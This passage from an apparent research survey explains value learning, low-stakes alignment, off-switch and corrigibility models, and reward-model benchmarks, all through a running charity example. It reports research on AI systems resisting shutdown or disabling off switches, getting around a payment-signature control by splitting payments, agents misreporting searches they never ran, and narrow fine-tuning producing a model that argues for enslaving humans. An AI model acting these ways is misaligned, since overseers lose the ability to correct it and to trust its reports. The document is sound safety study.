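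The narrow aim is to learn the smaller goals someone is already pursuing, such as making an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone, or fixing a bug without adding new ones. The system may correct the person's mistakes, but only those the person would recognise as mistakes.

Christiano thinks the ambitious aim is very hard to achieve. It requires answers to questions people are uncertain and inconsistent about, such as how to weigh their own welfare against other people's. It also covers subjects far from ordinary experience, including population ethics and technologies that don't exist yet. In many of these cases, he doubts there is any single thing a person wants.

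He gives three reasons why narrow learning might still achieve more than it seems to. First, many useful goals are clear even when people's ultimate values aren't. People want to stay in control of their AI systems, gain resources and understand the world better. Second, a system could pursue these goals with all its ingenuity and leave people to decide what to do with the results. Third, it could keep asking questions as circumstances changed, so it wouldn't have to work everything out in advance.

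Narrow learning could also improve how people think. A system might be unable to determine whether the charity should close the small class, but it could learn how the trustees want to deliberate and help them avoid errors, for example by pointing out a cost they had counted twice. The trustees' conclusion after long and careful deliberation could then be a better target than their first reaction.

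Christiano calls his remaining reason bootstrapping. People with good assistants can make more sophisticated plans than they could alone. If each assistant helps with the next short-term goal, people may achieve very complicated things without any system having to learn their deepest values.

Christiano also worries about this approach because a sufficiently clever machine could make much better long-term plans than any human, and people will eventually want to use them. Such plans would go far beyond fixing mistakes that people can easily recognise. He still expects narrow learning to make controlling very capable systems much simpler, but says the relationship between the two is poorly understood.

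Much of his case depends on whether a system can learn what "control" means. Trustees may react in exactly the same way whether they are in control or only feel that they are. If the assistant learns the concept from their reactions, it could learn to preserve the feeling of control rather than control itself.

In *What is narrow value learning?*, Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, instead defines narrow learning as producing behaviour that people want within some domain, without expecting it to carry over to new circumstances. Such systems can be ranked by the range of inputs they handle, from specific ones that learn which food someone likes to general ones that work out a person's life goals and help achieve them. If the range covers every possible input, the narrow aim becomes as demanding as the ambitious one.

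When a reader noted that the two definitions differ, Shah agreed but said he thought they pointed at the same thing. In the charity example, however, an assistant that pursued only the trustees' own monthly goals would be narrow by Christiano's definition but fairly general by Shah's, because it would face a very wide range of inputs. A system that serves modest goals can therefore still face inputs outside the range it was tested on.

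### When single decisions matter little

Mistakes are easiest to tolerate when no small group of decisions matters much. In *low stakes alignment*, Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if people care only about a system's average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it.

Developers then don't have to anticipate every difficult request. The system may handle a new kind of request badly for a while, but people react to the results, the developer retrains the system on those reactions, and its behaviour improves before the losses become serious. The error-regret mismatch is also less of a threat, because a rare, overrated output can do only limited damage before someone corrects it.

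Christiano's formal goal is to keep the total loss, compared with a system that does what people want, within a constant multiple of

ρ × k × √T

Here ρ is the largest loss a single decision can cause, k is the number of decisions the system makes before it can learn from a given one, and T is the total number of decisions. The worst possible total loss is ρ × T, so meeting the goal would limit the loss to about k/√T of that maximum.

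For a scheduling service that arranges a million meetings and retrains after every 100, the formula gives 100/1,000, or 10% of the worst possible loss, ignoring the constant. Retraining after every ten meetings would reduce that to 1%. Suppose the charity's assistant makes 400 important decisions in the year, and nobody can tell how each one turned out until the assistant has made another 100. The formula then gives 100/20, or five times the worst possible loss, so it guarantees nothing.

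The bound is provable for simple models with a convex loss. Neural networks don't fit that description, and Christiano argues only informally that they should behave similarly. His calculation also assumes a perfect measure of how good each decision is. He accepts that nobody has one, partly because the facts needed to judge a decision may not emerge for years. Low stakes therefore help when requests are unfamiliar, but not when people misjudge the results.

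Christiano acknowledges that low-stakes decisions can still add up to a dangerous situation. Even if every important change required thousands of small steps, things could deteriorate "in a thousand tiny pieces" if people didn't understand the steps. Trustees who divide the charity's work into small tasks might therefore approve every letter, payment and timetable and still not notice that the charity had gradually stopped teaching the children who most needed help.

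The GPT-4o update suggests that existing techniques have not solved the low-stakes problem, although one reader of Christiano's post later commented that they more or less had. OpenAI could reverse the update within days, but the correction came from people who judged the model by a different standard. Retraining on more of the same clicks would probably not have removed the flattery.

### Predicting values that nobody has expressed

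On the argument so far, unfamiliar requests are risky because nobody has reacted to anything like them. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) gives a more optimistic view. It calls the difficulty the *value generalisation problem*. People care about far more outcomes than they ever get to react to, so a system has to predict most of their values from a small sample. The problem grows with a system's abilities, because a system that can affect more outcomes has to know how people value more of them.

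Statistics can solve part of the problem. Spotify, for example, can use what similar listeners enjoy to predict whether someone will like a band they have never heard. But de Font-Reaulx doubts that this will work for highly personal situations or for events without precedent.

His solution starts from the observation that people predict each other's values all the time. He has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but he is confident the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom. He infers this from more basic values the cousin presumably has, such as staying healthy. A system could make the same kind of inference if it represented both how much people value things and why.

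In his formula, an outcome's total value is its value for its own sake plus its expected effect on other things the person values. Suppose Miriam values having flu at −100 and not having it at 0, and believes that a vaccine would cut her risk from 10% to 4%. Her expected loss from flu falls from 10 points to 4, so the vaccine is worth 6 points to her. If she dislikes the injection itself by 1 point, the total is 5. If she believed she was already immune, the total would be −1, and she would have no reason to get vaccinated.

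Inferring people's reactions from their other preferences works well for disasters. An assistant can infer that trustees would hate an empty bank account without seeing them react to one, because it would stop them from getting almost everything else they want. De Font-Reaulx argues that normal human attitudes to large catastrophes should be easy to infer for the same reason. If he is right, the most dangerous unfamiliar outcomes may be among the easiest to recognise as bad.

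The approach is less helpful when basic values conflict. The assistant can infer from the trustees' other values that closing the small class is bad for eight children and that opening the large one is good for thirty. To choose between them, it also needs to know how the trustees would weigh the two effects, which it can't infer from the structure of their values. The trustees may not have decided this themselves. De Font-Reaulx defines a person's value for an outcome as how they would judge it if they encountered it, but Shah points out that in truly new situations, people haven't yet developed the criteria they would use.

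The inference also requires knowing what people believe. The 6 points in Miriam's case could mean that she values avoiding flu at 100 points and believes the vaccine cuts her risk by 6 percentage points, or that she values it at 200 points and believes the cut is 3 percentage points. Both explanations fit her decision to get vaccinated, but they predict different amounts she would pay for a cure. De Font-Reaulx proposes using prior information about people's beliefs and values to choose between such explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann's result still applies, though, because that information cannot come from behaviour alone.

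People may also not weigh outcomes exactly as the formula does. De Font-Reaulx cites many neuroscience studies to support the idea that the brain computes expected value. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues emphasise evidence that people systematically depart from it, for example by misjudging very high and very low probabilities. This evidence is compatible with the basic idea that people pursue some things for the sake of others, since they can do that even if they calculate expected value badly. But a system that assumed they calculated it correctly would misjudge how much they value things.

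De Font-Reaulx leaves open what a system should do about values that rest on false beliefs. If someone smokes only because they think it is harmless, the system could help them smoke or serve the wishes they would have if they knew the facts. He supports his argument with examples but doesn't test it on a working system. The argument gives good reason to think that some values carry over to unfamiliar situations, but not that a system could make a charity's most finely balanced decisions without asking.

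### Standards that fit the role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept learned rewards for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, planning a trip or solving mathematics homework, but they would give a system with broad uses a different target. In narrow tasks, people usually know how to trade one consideration for another, such as price for quality, so a single score can represent what they want. A badly learned score also does limited harm if the system's abilities are limited.

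The judgments that train a chatbot are narrow in the same way. A labeler who ranks answers by how well they follow instructions is not judging whether they make the user's life better overall. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore doubt that the resulting reward model will be a good guide outside instruction-following. A developer could train several models and let the user switch between modes, but this would only combine narrow solutions.

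One proposal is that a system should follow standards that suit its role and that the people it affects have agreed on. A general assistant would do what a good assistant ought to do, which can differ from what the user would like at that moment. A charity manager's standards might include spending restricted donations only on their stated purpose and reporting bad results promptly. Under those standards, a flattering report to the trustees is a failure even if they enjoy reading it.

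*Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) gives an example from healthcare. Nurses may learn to focus on caring for the whole person and speaking up for patients, while physicians may focus more on accurate diagnosis and treatment. A system trained on the pooled preferences of both groups could lose that difference and suit neither role.

Standards also help with the question of whose preferences count. The charity's donors, staff, trustees and children want different things. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, study a system that tries to maximise the sum of several people's payoffs. They warn that people may misrepresent their preferences to get a better result for themselves. In one of their models, people show what they want by making choices that affect their own payoffs. Misleading the system means accepting a lower payoff from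 those choices, which can discourage exaggeration. This deterrent would be harder to arrange in a charity, where the children have no comparable way to show how much they care.

Role-based standards also have problems. People disagree about what a good manager does, and someone has to organise the discussion. Li notes that this kind of participation depends on social institutions that some communities lack, so it could increase existing inequalities. The system still has to learn what a standard means in practice, and much of the evidence will again be people's reactions to examples. A rule requiring honest reports helps only if somebody can tell when a report is dishonest. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues present their paper as a broad research agenda, not as a decisive argument for any one claim.

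### Widening use step by step

A developer could also start with narrow use and extend it gradually. The charity's assistant might begin by drafting thank-you letters, which staff check before sending. Their corrections would bring such letters within the tested range. It could then move on to grant applications, and later to small payments that staff can reverse. At each stage, the assistant would refer unfamiliar cases to a person.

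*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) analyses this approach mathematically. It starts with a choice between two unknown actions, one of which leads to permanent success and the other to permanent disaster. A system that learns only by trying things can't safely try either. If it can ask a human mentor, it can find out which action to avoid without taking it.

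Their method has four steps:

1. An ordinary learning algorithm proposes an action.
2. The system looks for the most similar earlier situation in which the mentor chose that action.
3. If even that situation is too different from the present one, the system asks the mentor what to do and copies the answer.
4. Otherwise it takes the proposed action, but it still asks the mentor now and then, at random, to keep learning.

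Plaut and colleagues prove that as the number of decisions grows, the system's average reward approaches the mentor's and the share of decisions on which it asks for help approaches zero. The system can therefore be expected to do only about as well as its mentor's judgement allows. The proof also assumes that what is safe in one situation is probably safe in a similar one. For example, a 3-millimetre spot on an X-ray should carry about the same risk as a 3.1-millimetre one. If the risk jumps at exactly 3 millimetres, the system needs a measure of similarity that treats the two as different.

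The number of requests for help depends heavily on how many features it takes to describe a situation. With *n* features and T decisions, the number of requests grows in proportion to T raised to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2). The table shows the results for a million decisions, ignoring constant factors.

| Features needed to describe a situation | Share of decisions on which the system asks |
|---|---|
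| 1 | 3% |
| 2 | 10% |
| 10 | 53% |
| 100 | 93% |

A calendar assistant might need only a few features, such as a meeting's time, length and invitees. A system managing a charity would need many more, so by this formula it would have to ask about nearly everything. The formula gives an upper limit, and Plaut and colleagues expect that training the system on existing data first could reduce the number of questions considerably. They also say the method isn't ready for practical use. It requires perfect measurements of similarity, and reliably detecting unfamiliar inputs is still a major unsolved problem. For example, a request to arrange a dismissal could look just like any other meeting request.

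### Staying uncertain about the target

A system that asks for help when a situation is unfamiliar may still be overconfident in situations it treats as familiar. Researchers have therefore looked for designs that give the system a reason to accept correction at any time. In an *assistance game*, a person and a machine share a reward, but only the person knows what it is, so the machine has to infer it from what the person does. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) introduced the formal version, which gives both players the starting probability of each possible reward.

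*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses this idea to study when a machine would let a person switch it off. The machine can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow or stop it.

Say the charity's assistant is considering a new fundraising campaign. It estimates an 80% chance that the campaign is worth 10 points to the trustees and a 20% chance that it is worth −20. Acting at once is worth 8 − 4 = 4 points on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the trustees always know which case they are in, they will allow a good campaign and stop a bad one, so proposing the campaign and waiting is worth 8 points on average. The assistant gains by deferring because the trustees' decision gives it information it lacks.

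Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person is perfectly rational, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the machine considers both good and bad outcomes possible. Waiting has no advantage if the machine is certain of its target, because it then has nothing to learn from being stopped.

People also make mistakes. If the trustees choose wrongly with probability *e*, waiting is worth 8 − 12*e* points, so acting at once is better if they are wrong more than a third of the time. This threshold is lower for a more confident assistant. If it estimates a 99% chance that the campaign is good, waiting is better only if the trustees are wrong less than about 2% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the logistic rule instead of a fixed error rate. Ignoring a poor judge is sometimes right, and they give the example of a self-driving car taking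 a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the child an off switch.

Making the system as uncertain as possible doesn't solve this, because a system that is too uncertain can't identify which actions are worth proposing and so becomes less useful. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, the system lost more usefulness when it had more actions to choose from, which suggests that the right level of uncertainty is harder to find in open-ended use.

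The main objection is that all this depends on the choice model. In the 80% case, suppose the trustees are wrong 5% of the time, but the assistant's model uses an error rate of 40%. The assistant calculates that waiting is worth 3.2 points and acts at once for 4, although waiting would have been worth 7.4. If the trustees are wrong half the time and the model uses an error rate of 5%, the assistant waits and gets 2 points instead of 4.

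A wrong choice model can also make the assistant more confident when it should be less so. If the trustees approve every campaign because the proposals are so well written, asking them adds nothing, and waiting is worth the same 4 points as acting at once. But an assistant that assumes they understand each campaign will treat every approval as evidence that the campaign was good. With each approval, it becomes less uncertain and has less reason to defer to them next time.

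The incentive can fail even when the person is perfectly rational. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that a machine with private information may still do best to avoid being switched off. Letting the machine and the person exchange a limited amount of information can make the machine defer less. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also point out that a machine with another source of information might disable its off switch, learn what it needs and only then decide whether to act.

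Deference itself causes some difficulties. *The Veto Variable* (2026) discusses earlier work by Milli, Hadfield-Menell and others in which a machine that acted on an imperfect person's underlying preferences could do better than one that followed orders literally. That gives developers a reason to permit some disobedience, but the benefit depends on how well the machine models the person. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), a paper on assistance games, still assumes that both players know the starting probabilities.

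*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example of the harm a programming error can do. A risky action is worth either 2 points or −50, with equal probability, and only the person knows which. A safe action is worth 1 point. One system in ten has a sign error that turns the −50 into +54. Such a system always takes the risky action, whatever the person says, because 2 and 54 are both more than 1. This loses 50 points in 5% of all cases, which lowers the overall average by 2.5 points. Even if every other case earned the maximum of 2 points, the average would be −0.6.

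Adding a shutdown command doesn't help if the system still decides whether to obey. Carey therefore considers a command that the system must obey whatever target it has learned. The person can then ask for the safe action and shut the system down if it does something else. This strategy earns 0.9 points on average. The error in Carey's example is in the reward function, not the choice model, but he expects many other modelling errors to cause similar problems.

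For the charity, such a fixed rule might be that the bank refuses any payment above $500 without a trustee's signature. The rule works even if the assistant has learned the wrong target, but only if the assistant can't get around it. In Carey's model, a faulty system that can avoid the situations in which the shutdown command works will do so if that raises its expected score. The charity's assistant might similarly avoid the signature rule by splitting a $5,000 payment into ten payments of $500.

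## Tests of whether learned preferences carry over to new uses

Suppose an assistant has learned from people's reactions to fundraising letters, and a charity now wants it to draw up budgets. The reward model might score budgets inaccurately. Even if it scores them accurately, the assistant might write bad ones. The training on letters might also have changed how the assistant behaves elsewhere, such as how honestly it answers a complaint. Each of these problems needs its own test, and a good result on one is weak evidence about the others.

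### Scoring unfamiliar requests

Researchers test a reward model by giving it answers whose quality they already know and counting how often it scores the better answer higher. RewardBench (2024), which pairs one good answer with one bad one, became the most widely used test of this kind, but its weaknesses soon showed. Many of its questions came from public tests that developers also use to evaluate chatbots. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) points out that in the mathematics questions, the good answer often has its result in a box and the bad one has it after a heading. A reward model can therefore pick the right answer from its layout. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the best reward models, higher RewardBench scores went with worse results after training.

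*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test of reward models. About 70% of its 1,865 requests are unpublished messages that people had sent to chatbots and agreed to share. The researchers checked that none of these messages overlapped with twenty common tests. For most requests, the reward model has to pick the one good answer out of four, so guessing would score 25% instead of the 50% it would score with two.

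The requests cover six areas: factual accuracy, mathematics, safety, keeping to the question, following precise instructions (such as "Answer without the letter u") and ties. A tie is a question with several equally good answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". The reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one, by a margin larger than any gap among the right answers. Otherwise, training could teach a chatbot to say "red" every time.

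Malik and colleagues did not use people's reactions to decide which answers were good, because people's preferences are subjective. For factual accuracy, they kept only the cases on which two language models agreed, discarding about 30%. A program checked whether answers followed precise instructions. In mathematics, they took the answer that most models gave and then checked every case by hand. The test therefore measures whether a reward model recognises a correct answer, which is only part of what people want.

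Leading reward models scored about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the first RewardBench. The new format alone could explain a drop of that size, because a model must now rank the right answer above three wrong ones instead of one. One model chose correctly 88.9% of the time on the old test. If its mistakes were independent, it would beat three wrong answers about 70% of the time (0.889³), and it scored 72.6% on the new test. The requests and subjects changed along with the number of wrong answers, so the drop doesn't show how much the unfamiliar requests contributed.

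A reward model's average score can hide a large weakness in one kind of request. The best model in the published ranking, an 8-billion-parameter reward model from Skywork, averaged 84.1% but scored only 66.3% on precise instructions, compared with 98.4% on keeping to the question and 96.7% on safety.

Malik and colleagues also trained their own reward models from the same language model, changing only the comparisons it learned from. One collection, Tulu, has 270,000 comparisons made by GPT-4o. The other, from Skywork, has 80,000 drawn from existing datasets. The table gives the percentage of correct choices.

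| Comparisons used in training | Factual accuracy | Keeping to the question | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | 74.3 | 71.3 | 81.1 |
| Skywork | 62.9 | 93.7 | 88.0 |
| Both | 73.3 | 88.9 | 89.8 |

Reward models trained on either collection learned some kinds of judgement better than others, and training on both kept most of the strengths of each. One would expect this if a reward model is most reliable on cases similar to those it was trained on.

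In mathematics, the underlying language model mattered more than the comparisons. A reward model built on Qwen 2.5, with 7 billion parameters, scored 71.6%, slightly better than one built on a Llama model ten times as large. Qwen models are already good at mathematics before they are trained as reward models. This is encouraging for transfer, because developers don't have to collect reactions on every subject the language model already understands. But a language model can't learn what a particular person wants the way it learns mathematics, from textbooks.

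### From test scores to better answers

A reward model that passes such a test should also improve a chatbot's answers. Malik and colleagues checked this in two ways.

RewardBench 2 first tested 113 reward models in best-of-n sampling. An 8-billion-parameter language model wrote 16 answers to each question in seven standard tests, and each reward model picked one. Reward models that scored higher on the RewardBench 2 benchmark tended to pick better answers. The correlation was 0.87, which is strong evidence that the benchmark measures something useful.

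They then used 17 reward models to train the same language model by reinforcement learning. It averaged 54.1 on nine standard tests before this training. The table shows five of the 17. (The two columns of results come from different sets of tests, so only the figures within a column are comparable.)

| Reward model | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest scorer, built on a different model family | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
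| Highest scorer from the policy's own family | 68.7 | 52.4 | 59.8 |
| The one that trained the best policy | 55.6 | 51.5 | 60.7 |
| A weaker one from the same family | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| The lowest scorer, trained on reversed choices | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |

The reward model with the highest test score was also the best at picking from 16 answers, but training on it improved the policy by only 0.4 points. Nine reward models were from the same model family as the policy and had learned from requests like those used to train it. Their test scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.7, yet the policies trained on them all scored between 59.5 and 60.7. The test scores were useful for identifying very bad reward models, but they barely predicted which of the decent ones would work best.

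Reward models worked less well for training a policy when they came from a different model family than the policy or had learned from different requests than those used to train it. Relaxing the penalty for moving away from the starting policy didn't close the gap between families. The older tests that Malik and colleagues tried also failed to detect these problems.

It isn't clear why the reward model's family matters so much. The error-regret mismatch may be part of the reason, since best-of-16 only chooses among answers that the starting model already writes, while training produces new ones. But that doesn't explain why a reward model from the policy's own family should work better. Malik and colleagues found that reward models slightly favour the answers of the language model they were built on, though they don't connect this with the training results.

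Developers are better off applying the training recipe behind a high-scoring reward model to their own system than downloading the model itself. A good score is necessary for good training but doesn't guarantee it.

### What one particular person wants

By March 2026, strong models were already approaching the maximum score on RewardBench 2, according to *IF-RewardBench* (2026), a test of how well models judge whether answers follow instructions. Some newer tests cover things that RewardBench 2 left out, including differences between people.

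*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses 2,830 questions that people had asked about the arts, their lives and society, each with a list of points the asker wanted the answer to cover. Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, wrote one answer to each question that covered the points and another that deliberately avoided them. Human raters gave the first kind an average of about 4.9 out of 5 for meeting the asker's wishes, and the second about 1.5. They also rated the second kind slightly less helpful in general, at around 4.4 compared with 4.9, so the pairs don't differ only in personal fit.

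Gemini 3 Flash was again the best judge, choosing correctly 72% to 76% of the time, depending on the subject. The Skywork model that led the RewardBench 2 ranking was correct 67% to 72% of the time. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

The reward models behind these figures received only the question and the answers, with no information about who was asking. Any accuracy above 50% must therefore come from features of the answers, and Ma and colleagues attribute it to wishes that the person shares with most people. A low score here mostly shows that people's wishes differ.

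Ma and colleagues then gave the reward models up to ten of the person's earlier questions, and accuracy fell. Ordinary reward models are not trained to use such a history, and the extra text seems to have interfered with their judgments. When a separate model first turned the history into a list of the person's likely wishes, accuracy recovered and often exceeded its original level. When the reward models were given the person's actual list instead, accuracy was nearly perfect.

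So the reward models could judge an answer to a new question against wishes that someone had written down, but the attempt to work out those wishes from the person's past failed. This is a reason for a general assistant to ask people what they want before relying on a guess.

Ma and colleagues also tested whether reward models that score higher on their test lead to better answers. They used six reward models to select answers from a very small language model, with half a billion parameters, and to train it. They then used a larger model to judge the answers against each person's list. The reward models' ranking on the test had a correlation of 0.26 with their ranking in best-of-16 selection and 0.37 with their ranking after training. Two earlier tests of personal preferences predicted the results less well. Ma and colleagues describe their test as a faithful predictor, but correlations of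 this size among six models could easily arise by chance. They defend the rankings by noting that they measured each model's accuracy on hundreds of questions, which makes each score more precise but doesn't make up for the small number of models.

### Judging an agent's work

Besides answering, an agent searches, calls other software, reads the results and tries again, so the reward model has to judge the whole sequence. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Agents via Planning*, built a test of this called Plan-RewardBench. Each case contains two attempts at the same task with the same tools, and the judge has to pick the better one. The attempts range from 2 to 64 turns and average about 11.

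The tasks fall into four groups:

- refusing a harmful request, including one that comes after several harmless steps;
- recognising that none of the available tools can help;
- planning a task with many steps and changing requirements;
- recovering after a tool fails or returns nothing.

Some of the worse attempts contain faults that would be hard to spot in the final answer. The agent may report a search it never ran or state a figure that contradicts the tool's output. In other cases, it follows an old plan after the user has changed the requirements or repeats a failed step unchanged.

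Reward models that give a score, reward models that write out a judgement and general-purpose language models all had serious difficulty as judges, and their accuracy fell sharply on long attempts. They often chose wrongly even though they were given the entire record, including every tool's output, whereas the person in the CUDA example saw only the log.

Three language models scored both attempts in each pair to decide which was better, and the researchers dropped pairs that were still ambiguous after further review. People checked a sample of 291 pairs. Two people working separately agreed well, most on refusals (0.86 out of 1) and least on complex plans (0.71). Real work includes ambiguous cases like those the researchers removed, so judging it is probably harder than this test suggests.

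*AgentProcessBench* (2026) uses human labels for each step an agent takes. Its results suggest that language models used as judges lean towards approving steps and have trouble telling harmless exploration from mistakes. Kongsilp's customer-service agents got worse after learning from failures that customers had approved out of politeness. A judge that approves too readily could also fill the training data with approved failures.

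Larger and more capable judges do better, but *ToolPRMBench* (2026) reports that size and general ability aren't enough without training on this kind of work. That fits the difference between the Tulu and Skywork comparisons. A good deal of what a reward model learns from judging chat answers applies to agents, but developers can't assume it can check a long record of actions.

### From chat to mathematics, and back

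The most favourable evidence for transfer comes from training policies on one kind of request and testing them on another. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, point out that earlier comparisons could not separate the effect of the request type from that of the reward, because developers usually train policies on mathematics with a program that checks answers and on conversation with a reward model.

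They separated the effects of the requests and the reward by keeping the training method fixed and varying each in turn. They trained versions of Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model that hadn't yet been trained as an assistant. Each version trained on 5,000 requests of one type: competition mathematics, questions with known answers from many subjects, or open-ended chat. The reward came either from an answer checker or from the Skywork reward model that had ranked first on RewardBench 2, which had no access to the correct answers.

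The first two columns of results give the percentage of mathematics and programming problems the policy solved. The last two give the percentage of conversations in which another language model preferred the policy's answer to a reference answer.

| Training requests | Reward | Mathematics (MATH500) | Code (HumanEval) | Chat (AlpacaEval 2) | Chat (Arena-Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
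| Mathematics | Answer checker | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Many subjects | Answer checker | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Many subjects | Reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Training on chat with a learned target improved mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics with the right answers, except on the hardest problems. On those, which came from a competition for strong school students, the mathematics-trained policy solved 14.3% and the chat-trained policy 11.7%. Mathematics training made the policy much better at conversation, but still far worse than the chat-trained one.

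Switching from the checker to the reward model changed little on mathematics requests, but on questions from many subjects it added nearly 13 points on one chat test and 8 on the other. Good answers to a competition problem have little room to differ except in the result, so a reward model provides little extra to learn from.

The pattern appeared again in an 8-billion-parameter model, and smaller reward models also worked. A second judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored every policy lower in conversation but still ranked the chat-trained policy first. The chat-trained policies wrote longer answers, which judges often score higher, but most of their lead remained when the scoring accounted for length and formatting.

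Chat training may have helped with mathematics because a good reward model already favours correct reasoning, as Yin and colleagues suggest. The policy may also have been capable of much of this reasoning already and needed only a little training to show it. Training on 1,000 chat requests raised the mathematics score to 76.4% and the code score to 83.5%, while conversation kept improving as the number of requests grew. Mathematics training also raised code scores, although it included almost no programming. Better formatting explains little of the gain, because the share of mathematics answers with faulty reasoning fell from 26.6% to around 20%, and correct reasoning with a badly formatted answer had been rare from the start.

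This is good evidence that training on a learned target can improve ability well outside the requests it was trained on, but weaker evidence that learned preferences carry over. Someone who asks a chatbot for help and someone who sets a mathematics problem both want a correct answer, so a good answer to either has many of the same qualities. Better reasoning alone wouldn't settle a choice like the charity's between its two reading classes.

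No users took part in the experiment. One model supplied the rewards and others judged the conversations, so if these models all rate certain replies higher than people would, the chat scores will be too high. The tests also consisted of single replies. Yin and colleagues left long agent tasks for later work, so their results don't show whether a policy trained on chat would act well when it can use tools, has hidden errors to report, and isn't watched at each step.

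### Effects outside the training task

Training on one task can also make a model worse at others. Yin and colleagues included two versions of the model that learned by copying 5,000 worked examples, without any reward. The version that copied chat conversations fell from 71.6% to 46.2% in mathematics. The version that copied mathematics solutions fell from 43.4% to 10.1% on difficult science questions. None of the policies trained by reinforcement learning lost nearly as much, so the training method can matter as much as the subject.

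The order of training matters too. When the chat-trained policy was then trained on mathematics with the answer checker, its score on one chat test dropped from 61.2% to 52.2%, while its score on the other stayed about the same. Mixing mathematics and chat requests under a single reward model avoided most of the conflict. That policy did about as well in mathematics as one trained on mathematics alone, and it scored 54.0% and 76.6% on the two chat tests.

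Kongsilp's agents got worse at telecom tasks they had never practised, even when they learned from true outcomes. So if an assistant gets worse at an unrelated task, that doesn't necessarily mean people's feedback was wrong.

These are all losses of ability, but narrow training can also change how a model treats people. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on programming tasks whose answers contained security flaws the user hadn't been told about. The model sometimes gave malicious advice or argued that AI should enslave humans when asked about unrelated subjects. This didn't happen when users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The code was just as unsafe in both cases, which suggests that the model learned something from the apparent intent to deceive.

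The experiment shows that a developer can't judge the consequences of narrow training by testing only the narrow task. It can't show that learning from people's reactions has the same effect, because the model was trained to copy examples, without human reactions or a reward model.

A few unrelated questions may be enough to expose a model that turns hostile across many subjects, but the models in Williams and colleagues' simulations that mistreated only susceptible users would be harder to catch that way.
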